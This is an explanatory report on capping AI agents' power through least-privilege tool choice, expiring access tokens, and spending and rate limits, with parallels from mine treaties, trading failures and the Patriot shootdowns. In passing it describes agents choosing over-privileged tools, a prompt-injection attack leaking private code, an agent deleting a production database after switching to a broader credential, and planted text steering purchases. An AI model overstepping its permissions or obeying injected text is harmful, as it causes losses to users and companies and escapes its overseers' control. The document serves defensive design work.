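Neither instructions nor general safety training fixed the problem. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and labelled each tool with its level of power. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1 percent of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8 percent, but the best result for five of the eight models was below a third. Yang and colleagues found that safety training cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, while its rate of over-privileged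 choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but a request to change an employee's manager is not harmful. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27 percent of tasks afterwards.

These results support the engineers' case for removing powerful tools from the list. In the simulated tasks, removing them would have had no drawback, because the ordinary tools always worked on the second try. A real personnel system might be down all day, and an agent without the powerful tools would then have to stop and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in most of the October tasks and completed only 19.9 percent of them. Stopping is still probably the right choice for a change that can wait until tomorrow.

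### Harmless permissions that combine

Checking permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. Suppose the shop sends refunds to the card on file instead of the card that paid, and a second agent may update customers' card details. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but an attacker could persuade the second agent to enter a new card and then complain to the first about a broken kettle. If the shop doesn't check whose order it is, the attacker receives another customer's refund.

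*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such chains before a company starts using its agents. The method links one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages create links in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer. The method keeps the links that could do the most damage and examines what each chain of agents could do together. It also covers agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access. It identifies what agents could do but does not predict what they will do, and each company has to decide how serious a link must be before it counts.

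Data can combine in the same way. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out relationships that none of the four reveals on its own. Even an agent permitted to read only one week of a calendar can infer that an event marked as weekly will happen the following week too.

Security engineers worry most about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The GitHub attack needed all three. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a fixed rule that would never let an agent have all three in one session. An agent that has read private data would still count as having access after that access ends, because it may remember what it read. In their simulation of the attack, the rule stopped the agent from publishing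 the stolen code, even after its access to the private repositories had ended. The rule would also block a programmer from moving private code into a public project after reading the project's public comments, unless the owner made an exception.

The refund agent would break this rule in its normal work, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money. The shop could divide the job between two agents. The first would read the message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The second would look up the order and issue the refund without ever seeing the message. An instruction planted in the message could still change the entries on the form, but the limit on arguments would confine the refund to the customer's own orders.

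## Time limits: weapons that switch off and permissions that expire

An agent with access to only one customer's orders can still misuse them months after settling the customer's complaint, unless its permission expires. Mines pose a similar problem because they keep working after the fighting has moved on. Since 1907, states have set legal time limits for weapons that trigger themselves.

### The one-hour rule for sea mines

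In 1907, states meeting at The Hague adopted a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The states acknowledged in the preamble that they could not ban these mines at the time. The convention forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

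The one-hour limit for drifting mines starts when the crew stops controlling them, not when they enter the water. The limit is a backup for supervision, since a crew can keep its mines active indefinitely while it controls them, but if it leaves or sinks, they can stay active for an hour at most. The rule for anchored mines was much vaguer. States promised to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If nobody was still watching the mines, states also had to warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

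States that did not yet own mines of this kind only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article still finds that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

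### 30 days and 120 days for land mines

The CCW's rules on land mines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), set numerical limits on how long some anti-personnel mines can stay active. The limits apply to mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. Under the technical annex, manufacturers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine 120 days after emplacement.

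Self-destruction means that an automatic mechanism destroys the mine. The backup is self-deactivation, which means that the mine stops working once it has irreversibly used up a part it needs, such as a battery. This is sensible because a battery runs down even if the mine's timer has failed.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines. After 30 days, up to 1,000 may have failed to self-destruct, and after 120 days, at most 10 may still work. If exactly 10 percent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in no more than 1 percent of those mines to stay within the 120-day limit (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). But one bad batch of electronics could affect both mechanisms, so the manufacturer cannot assume they fail independently.

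At those limits, 990 dead mines, still containing explosive, could lie among the 10 live ones. A farmer cannot tell which are which, so the field may stay unusable long after nearly all the mines have stopped working. The limits also give no protection at the start, since all 10,000 mines may be active on day 29. And the figures are standards for design and construction, which mines may fail to meet after months in mud or frost.

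The protocol lets armies use other limits instead of a timer. Soldiers may lay mines without timers inside a marked perimeter if they fence and monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. They may use mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees without the marked perimeter for up to 72 hours, but only if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away.

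States could also postpone compliance for existing stocks by up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. Belarus cited this clause in a 2004 declaration recorded in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and gives no figures. Negotiators later tried to agree on how long mines other than anti-personnel mines may stay active, but found no consensus possible, according to a 2006 paper in UNODA's records. The 1996 figures now matter mainly for states outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, including some that recently withdrew from it.

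### How an agent's permission expires

An AI agent usually proves its permission with an access token, a credential that another service checks at each request. When an employee starts the shop's refund agent, for example, an authorisation server issues a signed token that lists the issuer, the holder, the service it is for and its expiry time. The payment provider checks the signature and the time, and refuses the request if the token has expired. The expiry time is a hard limit because the agent cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

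*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), generally recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the risk is higher. It also suggests that agencies consider single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

Employees would find it tiresome to log in again every hour, so many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent sends to the authorisation server in exchange for a new access token. To cut the agent off, the server refuses the next exchange. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this means the provider does not have to make every access token revocable.

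Revoking an access token before it expires is often difficult. Many services verify a signed token without contacting its issuer, so they can keep accepting it after the issuer has withdrawn it. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidelines for research networks, warns that the standard revocation method may not apply to such tokens for this reason. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would let a company cut off a user with one request. The server would then have to revoke all of that user's active refresh tokens, but access tokens that services check offline could still work until they expired.

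Revoking an AI agent's access is a largely unsolved problem, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Revocation is hardest when an agent has passed some of its authority to sub-agents, because cancelling the first agent's access may not cancel theirs. It also leaves the agent's account in place, so South wants companies to delete a compromised agent's account from every connected system.

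### Naming the user, the agent and the task

Agents often act under a user's own login, so the records don't show whether the user or the agent issued a refund. South recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. An investigator can then trace a refund to both.

Researchers have also tried to tie tokens to tasks. Zhou and Zhang describe a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens with permissions matched to the task. In another system, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation, so the agent never has a reusable key. Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received, but it cannot correct a grant that was too broad.

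Another proposal at the IETF uses a chain of tokens with decreasing authority, each with its own expiry time and a link to the human who authorised it. In the refund example, the first token might let the agent handle complaints until the end of a shift. The agent could then give a helper a narrower token that covers order 4471 for ten minutes, and a final token would allow a single refund of $38. An attacker who stole the final token could use it only for that refund, and only until it expired.

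The standards are still taking shape. In February 2026, the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how companies should issue and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should depend on its task. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In June, the IETF group responsible for OAuth, the most common standard for access tokens, took up the question of agents acting for users, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (IETF, 2026). By then or soon after, individuals had submitted several dozen proposals.

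One of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Its contributors include staff from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, and an IETF working group has adopted it. An early version required every agent credential to have an expiry time, according to *AI Agent Authentication Authorization Deep Dive*. In October, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed adding information about the agents involved to tokens that cover a single transaction.

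### What a shorter lifetime saves

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour and its owner loses control of it at a random moment in its token's life. On average, half the token's life remains, so if nobody renews the token, the average number of further actions is 60 times half the token's lifetime in hours.

| Token lifetime | Average further actions | Most further actions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 720 | 1,440 |
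| 1 hour | 30 | 60 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 15 |

The loss of control may not come at a random moment. If the server issues a token when the agent starts a task, and the first message the agent reads contains a planted instruction, nearly all of the token's lifetime remains. In that case it is safer to plan with the last column, though 15 actions are still far fewer than 1,440.

Short token lifetimes give much less protection against fast agents. One coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, it would delete about 210,000 in seven and a half minutes, the average time left on a 15-minute token. South therefore suggests limiting how many times such an agent can use a credential.

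### Renewal has to involve a check

These reductions disappear if the agent can renew its token automatically. Suppose the refresh token lasts 30 days and the server grants every request for a new access token. The next table shows the average number of further actions, again assuming 60 actions an hour.

| Renewal | 24-hour token | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 7.5 |
| Automatic, until someone notices after 10 hours and blocks the next one | 1,320 | About 608 |
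| Automatic for 30 days, and nobody notices | About 21,600 | About 21,600 |

If nobody notices, the agent keeps access until the 30-day refresh token expires, an average of 15 more days whichever access token it uses. A shorter access token helps only if someone notices, because the agent then loses access at the next renewal, but most of the 608 actions happen before anyone does.

Even with automatic renewal, expiry protects against some thefts. An attacker who copies an access token from a log, but not the refresh token, cannot renew it. But an agent that goes wrong can keep renewing its own access, because it holds both tokens.

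A renewal therefore limits a misbehaving agent only if it includes a fresh check that the agent could fail. For the refund agent, the server could check the shop's complaints system and refuse a new token once an employee has closed the complaint. It could also check that the employee who started the agent still works there. The agent must not be able to supply this information itself. For higher-risk processes, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest leaving out refresh tokens and requiring the user to log in again. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also rejects "authenticate once, trust for the session" for agents, because their behaviour and circumstances change quickly.

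More frequent checks can be worse if people approve them out of habit. Let L be the token's lifetime and c the chance that each check catches the problem. If the checks are independent, the average time until the agent loses access is:

L/2 + L × (1 − c)/c

In Anthropic's trial, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught about 5 percent of dangerous commands. If people reviewed renewals equally badly, a 15-minute token would let the agent continue for an average of 292.5 minutes, or about 293 actions. An hourly review that caught half the problems would stop it after an average of 90 minutes and interrupt the user 8 times in an eight-hour day instead of 32. These averages assume that each review is independent, which probably makes frequent reviews look more effective than they are, because someone who has approved one renewal is likely to approve the next.

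South proposes that software allow routine, low-risk requests and refer unusual ones to a person. A message describing the request goes to a separate device, such as the person's phone, and the person can answer later while the agent does other work.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

A time limit can stop useful work halfway. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks by ordering equipment, creating accounts and enrolling the person in benefits. Tokens tied to a user's login session cannot cover such a task. If the agent's permission expires in the second week, the employee may have a laptop but no account. South would give the agent a lasting identity separate from the user's. That identity would also be a valuable target, since anyone who stole it could act across several company systems for weeks.

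A company can reduce this problem by reviewing the agent's permission at the end of each stage, for example after it has ordered the laptop but before it starts on the accounts. The agent can then keep the same identity throughout, while each token covers only one stage. Some tasks, such as moving a database that customers are using, have no safe place to stop. For those, the permission has to last for the whole task, or the agent must at least keep enough permission to restore the old version.

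When a token expires, an agent may also use a broader one, as the PocketOS agent did after a problem with its credentials. A company that shortens the lifetime of its agents' tokens should therefore check which other credentials the agents can reach.

### Work already in motion

An expired permission stops an agent from making new requests, but it does not necessarily stop what the agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang describe a report that an agent has queued. By the time the system sends it, the recipient may have changed or the user may have withdrawn approval. A sub-agent can also continue after the main agent has changed its plan, and a copy of a document can remain after the agent loses access to the original.

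Zhou and Zhang argue that systems should check permission again when it changes, and keep track of pending work. The mail system would then check the recipient and the approval just before sending the report, instead of relying on a check from hours earlier. The 1907 rule on torpedoes dealt with a similar problem. The crew could not control a torpedo after firing it, so the rule required the limit to be built into the torpedo. A queued message could likewise carry an expiry time, after which the mail system could delete it.

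Retries need a limit as well. If an agent sends a payment and receives no confirmation, it may send the payment again under the same approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose recording each approval and how many times the system has acted on it, in a log the agent cannot change. A payment system could use this log to refuse a second payment. They also point out that deleting steps from an agent's record of its work does not undo changes to files or requests it has already sent. Saved copies can restore the files, but the effects of a sent request may be permanent.

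### Expiry and the stop button

An expiry time, unlike a stop button, works without anyone noticing a problem or having a working link to the system. A payment provider rejects an expired token even when nobody is watching, and a mine's battery runs down even if the enemy has overrun the unit that laid it. Expiry also works against problems that no supervisor would recognise.

A stop button is faster than a time limit when people are paying attention. If a supervisor notices within ten minutes that the refund agent is misbehaving, and the button cuts off its access, the agent takes about ten more actions, compared with an average of 30 under an hour-long token. The supervisor can also respond to events, such as a family entering a weapon's search area, whereas a timer would let the weapon continue until it expired.

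## Limits on number, speed and money

The harm that a misbehaving system does before a supervisor stops it depends on how fast it acts and how much each action can spend or destroy. Limits on scale restrict both, which caps the total harm, but they don't ensure that any single action is right. For example, an agent with a limit of $200 per purchase can still buy the wrong printer.

### How much a mistake can cost

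For spending, the ceiling is:

Loss ≤ the smaller of C and r × t × v

Here C is the cap on total spending, r is the largest number of actions per hour, t is the time in hours until someone stops the system, and v is the largest amount one action can spend. The time t covers noticing the problem, working out the cause and cutting off access.

Suppose an office lets an AI agent buy supplies. The agent may spend at most $200 per purchase and $5,000 in total, and may make at most 30 purchases an hour. The table shows the most the office could lose under all three limits, and the most it could lose without the hourly limit, the total limit or both. It assumes that without the hourly limit the agent could make one purchase a second.

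| Time until someone stops it | Both limits | Rate limit only | Total cap only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $120,000 |
| 2 hours | $5,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $1.44 million |
| 10 hours | $5,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $7.2 million |

With the total cap alone, the agent could spend the whole $5,000 in 25 seconds. The rate limit extends this to 50 minutes, which gives a person a chance to step in. After that, only the total cap prevents further spending.

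Small details can weaken both limits. If the software counts purchases by the clock hour, the agent can make 30 just before ten o'clock and more just after, spending the full $5,000 within minutes. Requiring two minutes between purchases prevents this. A cap of $5,000 that resets every day allows $150,000 in a month if nobody notices. The amount charged may also differ from the loss. The office can return unopened paper, but a three-year contract at $150 a month commits it to $5,400, even though each payment is under the limit.

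### The American market access rule

Financial regulators have long experience with such limits because trading software was making expensive mistakes at high speed well before AI agents existed. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

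*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market, when a loss can still be prevented. A broker's controls must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades at high speed cannot loosen them or switch them off. The rule lets brokers delegate some legal compliance checks to customers that are themselves registered brokers, but they cannot delegate the financial thresholds.

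The rule contains no figures, so each broker chooses "appropriate" thresholds, much as an American commander chooses the time and area for an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The difference is that the SEC can later examine the broker's choice and penalise the broker for it. The rule also requires supervision. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

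### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because one of its servers did not keep track of how much it had already traded (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked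 the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

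Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees then saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

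Of the missing checks, comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it would have stopped the error soonest. With it, if a customer had asked for 1,000 shares, the router could not have kept buying after the first 1,000. The SEC gives this comparison as an example of a control that Knight lacked.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. Such a threshold would have acted later than the comparison, but it would have worked without anyone foreseeing this fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares did have a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so even a hard limit of $200 million would have stopped the router in about 80 seconds.

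The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Ten years later, an error at Citigroup's London trading company showed how hard and soft limits perform side by side. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the error and published detailed accounts.

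On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

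A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest with one click.

| Limit | Type | Effect on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million per stock | Soft | The trader overrode it |
| $100 million for the whole basket | Soft | The trader overrode it; the warning could not show the basket's value |
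| $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock | Hard | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| $4 billion for the whole basket | Hard | In place in New York but not in London |

A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading software rejected seven more orders and began to execute the rest, worth $189 billion. Other automatic controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled all the orders about 14 minutes after entering them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices dropped for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

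The soft limits stopped nothing. Poor design was partly to blame, since hardly anyone would read 711 warnings in batches of 18. But the trader also approved the final box, which was short and displayed the enormous total, so clearer warnings might have helped but probably would not have been enough.

The hard limits stopped only part of the error because they were poorly set. The limit of $2 billion per stock was 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader had intended. It blocked the largest orders and let the rest through, although the whole basket was a mistake. The FCA found that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one 11 days after the error.

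A hard limit at $100 million would have been safer still, but it would also have blocked genuine sales of $150 million. A firm can set a soft limit near the size of its usual trades and a hard one well above it, but someone has to review both. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup relaxed a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5 percent, raising the threshold to 15 percent. It did not review the new threshold until after the incident. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

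Citigroup also benefited from an unintended rate limit. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, so less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had been sold after 14 minutes. Supervision helped little because one monitoring team did not escalate the alerts and another sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The two regulators fined the company about £61.6 million in total.

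### Budgets for AI agents

Developers limit how many calls an agent makes to models and tools, how long it runs, and how many tokens it uses. A token here is a small piece of text, unrelated to the access tokens that prove permission. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

*Concordat* (2026) and *Agent Contracts* (2026) describe software for enforcing such budgets. *Agent Contracts* describes a soft and a hard form of enforcement. The soft form shows the model how much of its budget remains, to encourage it to use less. In the hard form, after each action, a separate monitor adds up what the agent has used and stops it if it has reached the limit. The monitor cannot interrupt a call to a model, so an agent that has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget can still make a $3 call and end at $12.90. *Concordat* reduces this problem by limiting the next response to the number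 of tokens left in the budget.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending by agents, drawn from public reports about 21 software projects for building them. Typically an agent retries a failing step for a few cents a time, and the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases show that the problem recurs in independent projects but not how common it is. Many of the usual remedies resemble Knight's monitoring screen, because they send an alert or stop the agent only after it has spent the money.

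Sub-agents can overspend even when the software checks the balance first. Suppose $10 remains and two sub-agents check at the same moment. Each finds $10 and spends it, for a total of $20. Khan found 11 reports of this kind. In a test of the flaw, agents exceeded their shared budget in all 30 runs, but they never exceeded it under three more careful designs. One of these designs was an ordinary counter that let only one sub-agent at a time change the balance.

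Another remedy is to combine the check and the deduction in a single step. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, does this for daily, weekly and monthly limits. *Concordat* instead gives each sub-agent its own share and subtracts it from the main agent's budget. An early version accepted negative shares, so an agent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$5 and have $15 left. The next version fixed this.

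Setting money aside in advance also reduces how many calls can run at once, because the software must reserve enough for each call to be expensive. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost. If each call costs $1 but reserves $5, a $100 budget allows only 20 calls at once instead of 100. The method also gives no firm guarantee of staying within budget with models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length may not cover.

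When limits overlap, a looser one can override a stricter one. Under *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If an owner has a policy of $1,000 per payment and adds another of $100, the agent can still make payments of up to $1,000.

### Signed spending mandates

Payment systems normally rely on a person clicking "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may pay for. If the user is present, they approve a specific purchase by signing a mandate for it. If not, they sign an "open mandate", which sets limits in advance.

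AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include a range for the amount, a set of permitted merchants, a total budget, the number of repeat payments and the dates on which the agent may pay. In its example, the user allows up to $200 at one shop, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent finds an item for $199 and signs a second mandate that names the shop, the amount and the exact order. The company that holds the user's card details compares the two mandates before it releases anything the agent can pay with. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this check to run in ordinary code, not in a language model, and recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

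A signature proves what the user allowed but not what the agent has already spent. To enforce a $1,000 budget, somebody has to keep a running total and refuse a $150 payment once the agent has spent $900. The figures also need clear units. AP2 defines the maximum amount in cents, and one of its examples writes $200 as 20000, but another writes 100.50, apparently meaning dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend 100 times the intended limit, a mistake much like the one Citigroup's trader made.

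Whether the limits in a mandate are hard depends on how the agent pays. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. When an agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar or another asset, the only automatic check is the currency's program, which has access to what the user's wallet signed but not to the mandate. In the worst arrangement tested, the wallet signs an unlimited approval. The user's mandate may set a limit of $10, but whoever holds the approval can take any amount and send it to anyone.

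The most common arrangement for agents is much safer, because the wallet signs the recipient, amount and expiry. But the signature doesn't cover the order, so a payment for one item could pass as payment for another at the same price. Anyone who has the signature can also trigger the payment, though they can't redirect it. A study by You et al. found that this was true of 98.7 percent of the 26,653 stablecoin payments sampled.

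A payment system can enforce a mandate perfectly and still allow a bad purchase. Aviv (2026) found in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's wishes if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on. A shop could plant text that persuades the agent to choose its worst $199 printer, and the purchase would still pass every check.

### Many small purchases and many agents

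A limit on each purchase does little to limit total spending if the agent can make many purchases. A dishonest or manipulated agent that may spend $200 at a time can make a $5,000 payment in 25 parts. A cap on the agent's total spending limits this, but if a company runs many agents, each with its own cap, together they can still spend more than any one cap allows.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A warning of rising prices then gave every agent a reason to buy at once. Every purchase was within its agent's limits, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With ten agents, the company stayed within its tolerance. With 1,000, the factor was 48, or about $12 million.

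Mohammadi's solution is a single account for all the agents. Before each purchase, software outside the agents deducts the loss that might remain after refunds and resale, and refuses the purchase if the account is too low. In the simulation this deduction was 52 percent of the price, so a $15,000 order used up $7,800. With this account the company never exceeded its tolerance. An attacker who split payments into small pieces moved $1.5 million under separate limits, but only $459,000 under the shared account, however small the pieces were.

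Stopping all the agents once losses reached $250,000 worked less well, because the information came too late. With instant information the company lost slightly more than it could tolerate, but with a delay of 50 time steps (the reaction time in the formula above) it lost 2.2 times as much.

The size of these effects depends on figures that Mohammadi chose, but the basic problem does not. Fifty agents with a cap of $5,000 each can spend $250,000 in total, and agents that run on the same model or read the same news are likely to make the same mistake together. The shared account let through all the routine purchases but only 14 percent of those in the rush, which would have been too few if prices really were about to rise. It also relies on correct deductions, and the company can still lose more than it planned if agents' losses are more closely linked than the software assumes.

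### One action that cannot be undone

A limit on value could have saved PocketOS's database only if the software had known what the agent's single call would destroy. Mohammadi notes that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each count as one action, though the resulting losses are very different.

Something other than the agent has to set the charges for these losses, because the agent could describe a non-refundable payment as refundable. In Mohammadi's design, trusted software identifies the type of action and charges anything it does not recognise at the highest rate that might apply. Deleting a database that has a separate backup might mean a few hours of work. Without a backup, the charge should exceed the whole budget, so that the software refuses the deletion or refers it to a person. This is more cautious than any spending cap, because the deletion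 itself may cost no money.

Some harms, such as publishing patients' medical records, can't sensibly be given a price. A company does better to withhold permission for such actions altogether than to budget for them.

### Fewer than ten submunitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions applies a limit on number to weapons, where almost every action is irreversible. It bans munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions over an area, but exempts those with fewer than ten if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. An exempt munition can therefore cause at most nine wrong strikes, and the condition on targets is meant to make those less likely.

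Neither the exemption nor a cap on strikes per weapon limits how many munitions an army may fire. A cap for the whole operation would, but weapons sharing one count have to communicate, and jamming can prevent that. A commander could instead divide the total before launch, as *Concordat* divides an agent's budget. Ten weapons with two strikes each can make at most 20 strikes, though one may use up its strikes while another finds nothing to attack.

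## Whether limits work when the surroundings are hard to predict

Operating limits give a person control only if that person can foresee what the system will meet inside them. The ICRC's demand that commanders judge every possible strike before launch depends on this foresight, as does a company's decision to let an agent work unattended for an hour. Supporters of limits argue that tight limits make the surroundings foreseeable, because few surprises can turn up in a small stretch of sea in twenty minutes. Critics reply that people can only set limits against dangers they have thought of, and that the worst accidents come from dangers they haven't.

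The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, meaning how often a system fails, from predictability, meaning how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Someone can understand exactly how a system works without knowing what will happen when they use it, as with the Harpy, which matches radar signals by a simple rule. The ICRC therefore regards all autonomous weapons as unpredictable to a degree. It thinks limits on the task, time, area and surroundings might reduce the problem "to some extent", but doubts that armies could use such weapons lawfully except in very narrow scenarios and simple environments.

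Limits can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. The surroundings may change after launch, as when an army returns a borrowed bus to its civilian route. A shorter operation makes this less likely, and a supervisor may notice the change. The system may also misread surroundings that have not changed, which calls for a narrower target profile and better tests. Or a limit may be specified but not enforced, because someone left a connection open or switched off a safeguard. Making that limit stricter does not help until someone checks that it is in force.

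### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main job of the American Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles, but their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that the batteries had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and probably the ninth. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft.

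The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, so they were "very broad". The Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

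A second check should have saved the Tornado. Allied aircraft carried a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, but the Tornado's device had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery could not fall back on the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The computer counted the lack of an answer as evidence of an enemy missile, although the faulty device was the likely cause.

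The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. They also had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The target profile permitted the shot, and according to FlightGlobal, a separate report by US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and within the existing rules.

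The Tornado case supports tighter limits, since a profile based on Iraq's own missiles might have excluded the aircraft. But this alone may not have been enough. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and a flight route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries.

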